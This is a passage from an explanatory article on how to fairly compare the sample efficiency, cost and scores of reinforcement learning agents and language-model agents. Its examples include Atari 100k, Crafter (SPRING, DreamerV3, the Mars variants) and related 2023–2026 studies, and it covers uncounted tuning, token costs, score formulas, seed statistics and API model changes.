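Three seeds is also a small sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) estimated that comparing median scores reliably on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs of each algorithm. Increasing one algorithm's runs from 5 to 100 shifted its median score by more than a third of its supposed improvement over a rival. Noise of that size could easily make two equally good agents appear slightly different, but it's much less likely to produce a sixtyfold difference in steps.

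### Practice that nobody counts

A learning curve leaves out the search for good settings, which can take far more experience than the final run. For each NoiseWorld grid, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tried 81 combinations of PPO settings with three seeds each, for a total of 243 training runs. The curve shows only the three runs with the best settings. An engineer starting on a new problem would have to do some search of this kind, so the published step counts here understate the experience the RL agent needs.

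Step counts can also make the language agent look more efficient than it is. Suppose a developer tries 30 versions of a prompt on a key-and-door game, plays ten episodes of up to 200 steps with each, and publishes the best version. With that prompt the agent finishes in 14 steps, but the developer used up to 60,000 steps to find it. The model's weights didn't change, but what the developer learned from those steps went into the prompt. This is a reason to develop a harness on some games and score it on others.

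*SpeedrunBench*, which tests how fast language agents can finish video games, concludes that allowing more trial runs per turn changed results more than the choice of model did. In one of its settings, the agent writes the complete list of button presses for a level. The harness plays the list and tells the agent at which frame it reached the goal, and the agent then edits the list, usually for 200 turns. When the agent could make up to 200 trial runs within a single turn, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 came close to the human world record on the first level of Super Mario Land. The test covered only two levels, and only one model on the Mario level, so the comparison with model choice is less certain than the finding that extra trial runs improve results.

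A hundred turns with 200 runs each would allow 20,000 runs. At 40 seconds a run, that is up to 222 hours of play, about 120 times the Atari 100k budget. A results table might describe the agent's experience as "100 turns".

An agent's starting material can also contain someone else's practice, which can let an agent finish a task it would otherwise fail, or hold back a capable one. On a level of the free platform game SuperTux, *SpeedrunBench* gave 11 agents a working but slow run of 9,498 frames that another model had produced. With this example, none finished in fewer than 8,412 frames. Without it, eight of the 11 finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames, so they had apparently stuck to the slow route when they were given one. The other three never finished without the example.

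The frame counts in these results measure only the length of the winning run, not the practice that led to it. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, or 44 minutes, compared with a human record of 40,435 frames. Speedrunners have spent decades finding the techniques behind records like that.

Step counts leave out the practice that some agents do in their own predictions of the environment. SimPLe took 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in its predictions of the game, about 150 times as many. Ignoring the predicted steps is reasonable if the aim is to limit trials on a real robot or patient, but they still use computing time.

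### What each step costs in computing

Researchers often use more computing to reduce the number of environment steps an agent needs. DQN adjusts its weights once every four steps, while BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a strong agent for Atari 100k, works best with eight adjustments per step. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the predictions of five copies of BBF. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is average human play, with the same 100,000 steps but about eight times as many GPU-hours (hours of computing on the kind of chip that trains neural networks). Making the network five times wider instead took 14 times as many GPU-hours and lowered the score to 0.72.

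Training an agent can also take longer than the play it learns from. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), three agents that practise inside learned models took 17, 27 and 75 hours to train on one GPU, using less than two hours of play in the game Breakout. For simpler agents, *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports two to four hours of training for the 400,000 frames of Atari 100k and one to two days for 40 million frames, so 100 times the experience took only about 12 times as long.

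For a language agent the corresponding unit is the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and a harness that resends the entire history on every turn makes the bill grow with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds k tokens, then over T turns the model reads

k × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. An episode of 200 turns with 500 tokens each comes to about 10 million tokens. A harness that sends only the current state would need 100,000. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that is $20 against 20 cents for the same number of environment steps. Discounts for text the model has just read can shrink the difference, but it remains large in practice. *LLMZero* (2026), which uses language models to search for good training strategies, compared a fixed sequence of prompts with an agent that kept its full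 conversation in view at every decision. The agent's bill was 73 times as high.

### A formula for the total

To compare the two agents in dollars, add up everything one task requires:

C = F/K + H + n(e + u) + m·a

- F is the cost of pretraining and K the number of tasks that share it. For an RL agent trained from scratch, F is zero.
- H is the cost of people's time for setting up, including writing the harness or choosing the reward.
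- n is the number of practice steps, including those spent on tuning. Each costs e in the environment and u in computing.
- m is the number of steps the finished agent takes in use, and a is the computing cost of choosing each one.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Pretraining cost $100 million, spread over a billion tasks, so F/K is 10 cents. The language agent costs $500 to set up, needs no practice, and takes 10,000 steps in use at 1 cent each. The RL agent costs $2,000 to set up because choosing its reward and settings takes longer. It practises for 10 million steps in a free simulator, at a total computing cost of $20. Its network is so small that running it afterwards costs almost nothing.

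| Situation | Language agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $600 | $2,020 |
| 1 million steps in use instead of 10,000 | $10,500 | $2,020 |
| Practice on a real robot at 1 cent a step | $600 | $102,020 |
| Only 1,000 tasks share the pretraining | $100,600 | $2,020 |

In the basic case, the two agents cost the same at about 152,000 steps of use, and beyond that the RL agent is cheaper. The result also depends heavily on the cost of people's time. If an experienced engineer could set up the RL agent for $500, the agent would cost $520 in total. On the invented learning curve, it would score 0.94 after 10 million steps, so it would be cheaper and score higher than the language agent.

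K is the hardest term to set, because nobody knows in advance how many tasks a model will serve. An engineer who pays by the token can usually leave out F/K, the pretraining cost per task, because the token price presumably already covers some of it and adding it would count that money twice. For the researcher, dividing by K would be a mistake, because the model uses all of its pretraining on every task, however many tasks share the cost.

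RL agents trained from scratch usually share much less between tasks. *Agentick* trained a separate PPO policy for each combination of task and difficulty, using 296 million steps in total. PromptPO avoids the language agent's main running cost, because the model only writes the program. Once the program works, running it takes about as little compute as running a small network.

### Small networks that explore for a language model

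Small networks need little computation to practise, and language models bring prior knowledge, so researchers have also tried combining them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* that the main obstacle for language models in unfamiliar tasks is the amount of computation that trial and error takes. A language model runs billions of parameters for every token it writes, and picks each token from a vocabulary of more than 30,000, even when it is choosing among perhaps four moves.

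SCOUT first trains a network of about 10,000 parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning on a CPU. The harness converts the network's best play into text, and a language model trains to imitate it before continuing with reinforcement learning. The six tasks include Sudoku, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a small Rubik's Cube. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had an average score of 0.18 before training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning alone. With SCOUT, it averaged 0.73 after imitation and 0.86 after the final reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 0.60, but it had no training on the tasks.

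On the hardest version of the cube, reinforcement learning alone solved 14% of cases after 24 GPU-hours, while SCOUT solved 90% after 9.6 GPU-hours. The scout's exploration took about ten minutes and no GPU time. SCOUT saves only computing, because the scout's trial and error still uses environment steps. It would therefore be a poor choice for a machine that performs one action a second.

A well-trained scout helped the language model but wasn't essential. When Wang and colleagues stopped a scout's training after a tenth of the usual time, it solved 55% of Sudoku puzzles. The language model that learned from it ended up solving 98%, so the scout mainly gave the model a starting point.

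The scouts trained with DQN averaged 0.83, almost as much as the finished language model. An engineer who needs only one of these puzzles solved could stop after the cheap first stage. The more expensive stages are easier to justify when one system has to do several jobs. A single language model that learned from all the scouts and then trained on five of the tasks in turn averaged 0.91 across those five, compared with 0.37 for a model trained the same way but without learning from the scouts.

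## How strong the baseline is and how scores are computed: the Crafter case

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) reported that a language agent, GPT-4 inside a harness, outscored several reinforcement learning agents at the survival game Crafter. The agent, also called SPRING, was listed with 0 training steps and scored 27.3% with a reward of 12.3. DreamerV3, the best RL agent in the paper's results table, scored 14.5% with a reward of 11.7 after 1 million steps. Other researchers have since rerun agents of both kinds and built stronger ones. Their results help show how much of SPRING's lead came from the language model, from weak baselines, and from the way Crafter computes its score.

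### The game and its rules

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The player looks for food, water and somewhere safe to sleep, fights zombies and skeletons, and gathers materials to make tools. The game generates a new world for every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. There are 17 actions and 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood, one of the easiest, to collecting a diamond, one of the hardest. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which takes a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron to make.

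An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point it regains or loses. The reward for an episode is therefore close to the number of achievements unlocked. Hafner allows agents 1 million steps and gives them only a small picture of the area around the player, with the inventory below it, as input. For comparison, five human experts played 100 games after reading instructions and practising for up to several hours. They averaged a reward of 14.3 and scored 50.5%.

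### How SPRING plays

SPRING first turns Hafner's paper into a manual. A program splits the paper's source text into paragraphs, and a language model judges whether each one would help a player. The model then answers four questions about the relevant paragraphs, which cover useful information, objects to seek or avoid, objectives and their requirements, and actions and their requirements. After the model removes duplicates, the harness adds the answers to every prompt during play.

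A second program compares each square of the screen with the game's own pictures of trees, cows and so on, and writes a short description that gives the nearest object of each kind, its distance and direction, and the player's health and inventory. GPT-4 then answers nine fixed questions at every step, such as whether the last action succeeded and whether the player meets the requirements for each candidate action. For each question, GPT-4 sees the manual, the last two screen descriptions and its answers to only the earlier questions that bear directly on it. The harness finds the name of an action in the ninth answer and performs it. A long game of 500 steps takes 4,500 queries, which Wu and colleagues priced at up to $270.

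### What the zero leaves out

The 0 is accurate in that GPT-4's weights never changed and the scored agent didn't practise, but it leaves out GPT-4's pretraining, which must have included a great deal about Minecraft. Wu and colleagues point out that Crafter came out after the model's training data ended in September 2021, so GPT-4 had probably not read about Crafter itself. But Crafter borrows many of Minecraft's rules, and researchers later built Mars, an altered version of Crafter, to separate prior knowledge from learning during play.

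The 0 training steps reported for SPRING also leave out the manual, which is a form of leakage because it gives the requirements that an RL agent has to discover by trial and error. Without the manual, SPRING's reward fell from 12.3 to 0.5, below the 2.1 that random play earns. When Wu and colleagues deleted only the lines about needing a table to make a wooden pickaxe, the reward fell to 9.4. GPT-4 eventually worked out the missing rule by trying things, but it lost time doing so. Later results can depend on the same text, since *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives SPRING's manual to its Crafter agents.

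The developers' own trial games are also left out. Wu and colleagues report that differently worded questions worked as well, so they must have run other games to test those wordings.

Some of the RL agents in the table were also weak baselines. Plan2Explore and RND scored about 2% in a separate evaluation in which Hafner gave agents no reward from the game. PPO scored 4.6% with settings that other researchers had tuned for Atari. ELLM, an RL agent that gets its goals from a language model, was trained for 5 million steps and has no reported score. SPRING's claim to have beaten reinforcement learning therefore depends mostly on its lead over DreamerV3.

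### How the score works

Hafner's score summarises how often an agent unlocks each achievement:

S = exp( (1/N) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here N is 22 and sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, in percent. The formula is a geometric mean, shifted by 1 so that a single achievement at 0% doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

Suppose one agent unlocks each of the 22 achievements in 20% of its games. Every term in the sum is ln 21, so the score is 21 − 1 = 20. A second agent unlocks 11 achievements in 40% of its games and never unlocks the other 11. Half of its terms are ln 41 and the other half are ln 1 = 0, so its score is √41 − 1, or about 5.4. Both agents unlock 4.4 achievements in an average game and earn about the same reward.

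Hafner wanted the score to favour agents that explore widely. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) gives a typical example: reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. Whatever the other success rates are, the first change multiplies 1 + S by about 1.032 and the second by about 1.005. Hafner acknowledges the drawback that agents train on the reward, which may rank them differently from the score.

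Missing one easy achievement can also lower an agent's score a lot. SPRING never placed a stone, because Hafner's paper doesn't describe placing one as useful, although human experts did so in 90% of their games. If SPRING had placed a stone in every game, its reward would have risen by about 1 and its score from 27.3% to about 34%.

The score also depends on which episodes count. Under Hafner's rules, an RL agent's success rates cover every episode in its one million training steps, including those it played while still acting almost at random. For example, an agent might play 2,000 short episodes in its first 500,000 steps without ever making a stone pickaxe, then play 1,000 longer episodes in the next 500,000 steps and make one in 60% of them. Its official success rate would be 20%, a third of its rate in the second half of training.

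SPRING has no such learning period, so its score measures only the finished agent. The human experts' practice didn't count towards their score either. Reward is a fairer comparison, because Hafner averages it over only the last 100,000 steps. SPRING beat DreamerV3 by 88% in score but by 5% in reward, and the reward gap of 0.6 points is small next to DreamerV3's reported spread of 1.9.

### Agents with the same reward and different scores

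Results from other agents show the same effect. In *AdaRefiner*, Zhang and Lu (2023) used GPT-4 to suggest sub-goals to a PPO agent. A smaller language model, which they kept training while the agent played, wrote the prompts for GPT-4. After 1 million steps AdaRefiner had a reward of 12.3, the same as SPRING, but a score of 15.8%. After 5 million steps its reward was only slightly higher, at 12.9, but its score had risen to 28.2%.

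The gap at 1 million steps probably has two causes. SPRING was much better than earlier RL agents at hard achievements such as collecting iron, which count heavily in the score formula. AdaRefiner's score also included the agent's early failures if it was computed by Hafner's rules.

Reward and score can even rank language agents differently. *AgentKit* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), mostly by the same researchers who built SPRING, presented a successor that plans explicitly and keeps notes on what it learns. Its reward of 12.8 was higher than SPRING's, but its score of 20.6% was lower. The researchers observed that SPRING tended to unlock minor achievements, such as eating a plant, at random, which raised its score more than its reward. An engineer who wants an agent that reliably makes tools would reasonably prefer AgentKit, while a researcher interested in exploration might prefer SPRING.

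### How much came from the scaffolding

SPRING's result depends heavily on its harness, as other agents built on GPT-4 make clear. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, list four of them:

| Agent | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, asked to reason step by step | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions | 8.3% | 7.4 |
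| Reflexion, which also writes notes on its failures | 12.8% | 10.3 |
| SPRING | 27.3% | 12.3 |
| Random play, for comparison | 1.6% | 2.1 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored only slightly above random play, and three of the four agents scored below DreamerV3. The gain from Reflexion to SPRING includes the effect of the manual, so it can't be attributed to the nine questions alone.

Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the manual and the questions separately and together. GPT-4 got a reward of 2.4 with only the manual, 0.5 with only the questions, and 12.3 with both. Most of the gain came from combining them, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between the manual and the questions. The order of the questions also mattered. When GPT-4 received all nine as a simple list and could see every earlier answer, the reward was 4.3, and the researchers noticed that it often ignored those answers.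 A general instruction to think step by step gave a reward of 7.3, with a large spread of 4.4 between trials. With the complete harness, the weaker GPT-3.5 got 3.3.

The result therefore reflects the model, manual and harness together, just as an RL result reflects the algorithm, network and settings. In 2023 it was evidence that such a combination could beat existing RL agents at Crafter. It is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do in another game without a comparable manual, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

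### What RL agents have scored since

RL agents improved quickly, partly because the early baselines were poor. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) enlarged PPO's network and changed how it scales its activations and the returns it learns to predict. This raised its score from 8.2% to 15.6%, slightly above their own run of DreamerV3 and more than three times the PPO score in SPRING's table.

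They then added Achievement Distillation, which trains the network to recognise which achievement comes next. The resulting agent scored 21.8% with a reward of 12.6, so an RL agent with no language model had passed SPRING's reward within the same year.

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next screen. A PPO agent trained on real play and, after the first 200,000 steps, also on the transformer's predictions. The agent scored 27.9%, about the same as SPRING, and was the first to earn a higher reward than human experts (14.8 against 14.3).

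The best result at 1 million steps is now 35.6%, from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adds a method called ITC to the 2025 agent. When a world model predicts the game, objects can vanish, double or turn into something else from one screen to the next. To reduce these errors, ITC decides for each square of the next screen whether to copy a square from the last one or generate a new one.

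| Agent | Steps | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2021 version | 1 million | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| PPO, 2023 version | 1 million | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| Achievement Distillation | 1 million | 21.8% | 12.6 |
| Transformer world model, 2025 | 1 million | 27.9% | 14.8 |
| ITC, 2026 | 1 million | 35.6% | 15.9 |
| SPRING | 0 | 27.3% | 12.3 |
| Human experts | up to several hours of practice | 50.5% | 14.3 |

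The two newest agents played Craftax-classic, a near-copy of Crafter, so small differences from the older results may come from the game. The table gives their rewards in points, converted from the published percentages of 22.

The 2025 agent needed about 1 million steps to match SPRING's score. ITC had a score of 20.1% after 500,000 steps, so it needed between 500,000 and 1 million. ITC's reward of 13.9 after 500,000 steps was already higher than SPRING's.

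With a larger budget, RL agents have also passed the human score. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* presents EMERALD, another agent that practises in a learned model, which scored 58.1% after 10 million steps. That score comes from 256 games played after training, so it leaves out the early failures that count against the agents in the table. EMERALD collected a diamond in 0.5% of games, against 12% for the human experts, but placed a furnace in 96%, against 32%. The experts may have seen no need for a furnace in many of their games.

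An RL agent combined with a language model is also competitive. Liu and colleagues' agent, DLLM, queries GPT-4 for five goals every ten steps and receives extra reward for reaching them in its predicted version of the game. It scored 26.4% after 1 million steps and 38.1% after 5 million.

Hafner set the limit of 1 million steps to keep the benchmark from becoming a contest of computing power, and it has little to do with how much practice is feasible. According to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Craftax-classic runs 250 times as fast as the original and allows training runs of more than 1 billion steps. Dedieu and colleagues also trained a simpler agent, with no predicted play, in 15 minutes on one GPU. Its reward was 12.2, almost the same as SPRING's, though its score was only 16.8%. An engineer who needed an agent for this game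 would have little reason to pay up to $270 a game for GPT-4.

### Tuning and built-in knowledge

Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own agent than the agents they compare it with. Hafner tuned Rainbow for Crafter because its Atari settings worked badly, but kept the Atari settings for PPO. Rainbow scored 4.3% and PPO 4.6%, but because only Rainbow was tuned for Crafter, these similar scores show little about which algorithm is better.

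Kim and colleagues handled this well by rerunning the 2025 agent with two sets of settings. It scored 24.9% with its original settings and 27.2% with the settings they had chosen for ITC, while ITC scored 35.6%. Of the 10.7 points between the first run and ITC, about 2.3 came from the settings and 8.4 from the new method. Without the second run, the whole difference would have appeared to come from the method.

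The same check is useful for language agents, whose prompts are a kind of setting. If developers spend weeks improving their own agent's prompt, the other language agents in the table should get similar effort, or at least the same manual and screen description.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which RL agents qualify as general methods. Dedieu and colleagues exclude Achievement Distillation because, they argue, it uses outside knowledge of how Crafter's achievements depend on each other. Moon and colleagues, who developed the method, say their agent is given neither the number of achievements nor their order. The method does assume that rewards mark achievements and that the achievements follow the same structure in every world, which is true of Crafter but not of most games.

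Dedieu and colleagues' agent also has helpful assumptions built in. It divides the screen into squares of 7×7 pixels, the size of Crafter's tiles. Its score fell from 27.9% to 18.3% with 5×5 squares, and to 10.1% with 9×9 squares. Matching the tile size gives the agent much less information than a manual would, but it raised the score by about 10 to 18 points.

### Seeds, averages and lucky runs

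An RL agent's result depends partly on its random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and the chance events in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) made this widely known. In one experiment, they ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. Moon and colleagues, Dedieu and colleagues, and Hafner all used ten seeds for Crafter.

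The ± values reported for Achievement Distillation (21.8 ± 1.4) and the 2025 agent (27.9 ± 0.6) measure different things. The first is a standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ. The second is a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, a standard error of 0.63 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0, so the 2025 agent's scores varied more from run to run than Achievement Distillation's.

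Reporting only the best run inflates a score. If the scores of runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That would raise Achievement Distillation's score from 21.8% to roughly 23.9% with no change to the agent. Choosing the best of ten prompts inflates a score in a similar way if the same games are used to choose the prompt and to compute the final score.

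In 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommended two methods that many researchers have adopted, the interquartile mean and the bootstrap interval. Neither can make up for having very few runs. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. If eight runs score 10, 14, 15, 15, 17, 19, 20 and 34, their mean is 18, but their interquartile mean is 16.5 because the lucky 34 no longer counts. A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain the interquartile mean is. A computer draws eight results at random from the eight, allowing repeats, calculates their interquartile mean, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means.

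Language agents have often been scored on fewer games because each game was expensive. Fifty games of SPRING at $270 each would have cost $13,500. SPRING's results come from five trials and AgentKit's from three. Over three games, an achievement that the agent unlocks once has a success rate of 33%. Removing one such unlock from AgentKit's results would lower its score from 20.6% to 17.4%. Small samples can also lower an agent's score. An agent that unlocks an achievement in 5% of games has an 86% chance of never unlocking it in three, and would then get no credit for it.

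The choice of worlds also matters. *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026), which trains small language models on Crafter, reports results for the worlds the models practised in separately from results for new ones. An average over both would have mixed memory of particular maps with skill at the game. Over ten rounds, each with one new world, its method raised the average of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the new worlds from 7.19 achievements to 8.40.

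### When the model behind an API changes

Most language agents reach their model through an API, a paid connection to a company's servers, and the company decides which versions to offer. Wu, Fan and colleagues reran SPRING from its official code with GPT-4-turbo, which is newer and cheaper than the original model and comes from the same company. The score fell from 27.3% to 7.7% and the reward from 12.3 to 7.1. Most of these researchers had built SPRING, so inexperience with the code probably doesn't explain the drop.

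They suspect two causes. GPT-4-turbo seemed worse at spatial reasoning, and it followed instructions more consistently, which can leave an agent stuck when the manual is incomplete. For example, Hafner's paper doesn't state how much wood a table needs, and an agent that behaves more randomly may collect enough by accident. The rerun covered only three trials, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. Kim and colleagues' rerun of the 2025 RL agent came within about 3 points of the published score.

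Developers can tune a harness to one model's habits without noticing, and a model with better general abilities may then do worse in it. When a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original experiment, whereas researchers can still use an RL agent's code to train a similar agent years later. Language models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. For other models, researchers can at least record the dated version they used, as Wu, Fan and colleagues did with GPT-4-0613, and rerun older agents alongside new ones while the model is still available.

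## Separating what the model already knew from what it learned

SPRING's score on Crafter doesn't show how much GPT-4 worked out during play and how much it already knew or read in the manual. The simplest way to separate the two is to score an agent before and after practice. Let S(0) be its zero-shot score and S(n) its score after n episodes. Then

S(n) = S(0) + G(n)

S(0) measures the skill an agent already had before playing the game, and the gain G(n) measures what it learned by playing. Suppose a language agent solves 60% of new key-and-door maps at the first attempt, and 80% after it has played 20 others and kept notes. Its S(0) is 0.6 and its gain is 0.2. An RL agent that starts near 0 and also reaches 80% learned nearly all of its skill in the game.

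The sum always holds, but it doesn't cleanly separate prior knowledge from learning. An agent can learn during its first episode. If the map shows the key as Q and the door as Z, the agent may try Q on Z, find that it opens, and win. The zero-shot score then includes that discovery as if it were prior knowledge. In Crafter, where one episode can last hundreds of steps, much of the learning may happen this way. Prior knowledge also makes practice more useful, because an agent that knows keys open doors learns more from a failed attempt than one that doesn't. And an agent that starts at 95% can gain only 5 points, however well it learns.

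### Playing with and without a history

*PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) applied this idea to GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, in three small games. With full history, the prompt contained the states, actions and rewards of 100 practice episodes. With no history, it contained only the task description and the current episode. A third condition kept the history but replaced the real rewards with random ones. If GPT-4o did as well with random rewards as with real ones, it couldn't have been learning from the rewards.

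| Average reward over 100 test episodes | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no history | −0.07 | 0 | −569 |
| GPT-4o, history with random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −808 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.20 | 0.66 | −697 |
| PPO after 100,000 episodes | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |

The clearest result is in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a 4×4 grid of ice without falling into a hole. Without a history, GPT-4o never succeeded and fell in after three or four steps on average. With one, it crossed in 66% of episodes. Nearly all of that skill came from practice, and it depended on the real rewards.

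The blackjack result is much weaker. Single games vary so much that an average over 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.09. The gain of 0.27 is only about twice the standard error of the difference. Even perfect play loses slightly on average under the usual rules, so a reward of 0.20 must be partly luck.

In Taxi, where the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger, GPT-4o did worse with 100 episodes of history than with none, so the gain was negative. The researchers suspect that the long record distracted it. None of the agents delivered a passenger. PPO scored −100 by driving around until time ran out, which avoided the penalties for illegal pick-ups.

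Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger note that GPT-4o is far larger than the networks they compared it with. In Frozen Lake, GPT-4o needed about 6 steps per episode, close to the shortest possible route, while PPO needed about 35. The ice in the standard game sends the agent sideways two times out of three, so winning as often as GPT-4o did in 6 steps is hardly possible. The two agents may have played versions with different amounts of slipping, which would affect the comparison with PPO but not the one between GPT-4o's three conditions.

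### Changing the rules

A model that has read about a game may start with a high score and have little left to learn. Researchers can prevent this by changing the game so that common sense gives wrong answers. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this to Crafter by altering the terrain (lava may be safe to walk on), the survival rules (cows may attack, and eating a zombie may restore health) and the recipes and tools (mining stone may yield diamonds, and a table may require diamonds instead of wood). A program checked that a player could still unlock every achievement.

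Before its play was tested, GPT-4 answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the original Crafter correctly, so it had prior knowledge for the new rules to contradict. The quiz doesn't show where this knowledge came from, since anyone familiar with Minecraft could answer many of the questions. Adding Crafter's real rules to the prompt raised GPT-4's reward in the original game only from 7.7 to 7.9, which also suggests that it already knew most of them. The maximum reward is about 22, so knowing the rules evidently isn't enough to play well.

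They then compared several agents in the original game and in seven altered worlds. The table gives the average reward of three of them in six of the eight worlds. The ReAct agent, built on GPT-4, receives only a short stretch of recent history. The rule-writing agent is GPT-4 in a larger harness that prompts it after each subgoal to write down any rules it has inferred. It had five episodes to build its list. DreamerV3 trained from scratch in each world for 1 million steps.

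| World | ReAct | Rule-writing agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Crafter | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| New terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| New survival rules | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| New recipes and tools | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| New survival rules and recipes | 1.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three changed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

DreamerV3 serves as a control because it has no common sense to mislead it, so its losses show roughly how much harder each new world is. In the world with new survival rules and recipes, DreamerV3 lost 1.9 points and the rule-writing agent lost 5.7. The 3.8-point difference is a rough estimate of how much GPT-4's wrong expectations lowered the rule-writing agent's score. With all three kinds of change, DreamerV3 lost 6.4 points, so the harder game accounts for much of the rule-writing agent's collapse there.

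An RL agent can also learn misleading expectations. Tang and colleagues moved a DreamerV3 agent trained on ordinary Crafter into the altered worlds without retraining it. Its reward fell from 11.5 to 3.0 with new recipes and to 1.2 with all three changes.

Wrong expectations hurt GPT-4 partly by stopping it from trying things. In one world, mining a diamond by hand yields coal. Mining a diamond in ordinary Crafter takes an iron pickaxe, so GPT-4 didn't try it without one and couldn't discover the rule. It once mined a diamond by accident and received coal, but wrote down that mining a diamond yields a diamond. After five episodes, its list of rules covered at most 28% of the true ones.

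Telling GPT-4 the rules solved only part of the problem. In the world with new survival rules and recipes, ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9 when the prompt included those rules and recipes. This was still 3 points below its reward in the original game when the prompt included that game's rules. In one case, GPT-4 correctly noted that a table requires diamonds but then planned to collect wood for it.

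Skilled human players earned rewards of 16 to 18 in the altered worlds after five episodes of practice, so people can learn these worlds quickly. They already knew Crafter, though, and Tang and colleagues don't report how well the players did on their first attempt.

This method's weakness is that it tests two abilities at once, learning new rules and letting go of old ones. An agent that fails in Mars might still learn well in an unfamiliar world where it had no expectations. The results also come from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and nine games per world. The prompt told the model that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's, so an agent without that warning might do worse.

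### Hiding the meanings

Another approach keeps the game's rules but removes the clues that connect it to everyday knowledge, as Dubey and colleagues did by using plain coloured blocks. Players of the redrawn game were slower, died 11 times on average, and explored many more places. They also took longer to get from the key to the door, so knowing what a key is for helped people even after they had picked it up.

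The extra time on the redrawn game measures the value of the clues only if the redrawing didn't make the game harder in other ways. Dubey and colleagues' RL agent serves as the control, and its performance barely changed when the pictures lost their meaning.

With language agents, researchers can replace names instead of pictures. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that simulate games, mostly MiniGrid environments, and used the programs to plan moves. When they replaced the names of environments and objects with less informative labels, the agents' rewards fell.

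Changing the names in a game may not disguise it, because a model can recognise the game by its structure. In 48 of the 50 runs with replacement labels, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid. The researchers note that these mentions don't prove the model relied on what it knew about MiniGrid, but they do show that the new labels failed to hide the source.

In a separate test, the model saw only sequences of actions and numbered observations, with no description or rewards. In most runs of a game with a locked door, it worked out which number was a key and which action opened the door. A key behaves the same way whatever its label, so replacing K and D with Q and Z in the invented game would slow a good model down without removing its advantage. The model could still test whether one object opens another.

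Some clues can't be recovered this way. The model never identified lava as dangerous, because nothing it saw showed what lava does. This is a weakness of the method, since removing a name can also remove information that every player needs. The drop in score then reflects a worse description as well as the loss of prior knowledge.

### One guess against the full process

Six and colleagues also separated prior knowledge from learning by stopping their method early. Their system, Pinductor, gives the model a description of the game and ten recorded demonstrations. The model writes a four-part program that describes how the game starts, how actions change it, what the agent sees and when it earns rewards. Pinductor scores how well the program predicts what the agent saw in the recordings and sends the errors back to the model for revision. A planner then uses the best program to choose moves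 in three real episodes, and the model revises the program again after each one.

The control was the model's first program, without any revision. If it won as often as the final program, revision would have added little.

| Game | Games won with a single guess | Games won with the full process |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (walk to the goal) | 30% | 100% |
| Corners | 14% | 83% |
| Lava | 8% | 83% |
| Four Rooms | 5% | 80% |
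| Unlock | 11% | 53% |
| Block (stacking blocks) | 49% | 60% |

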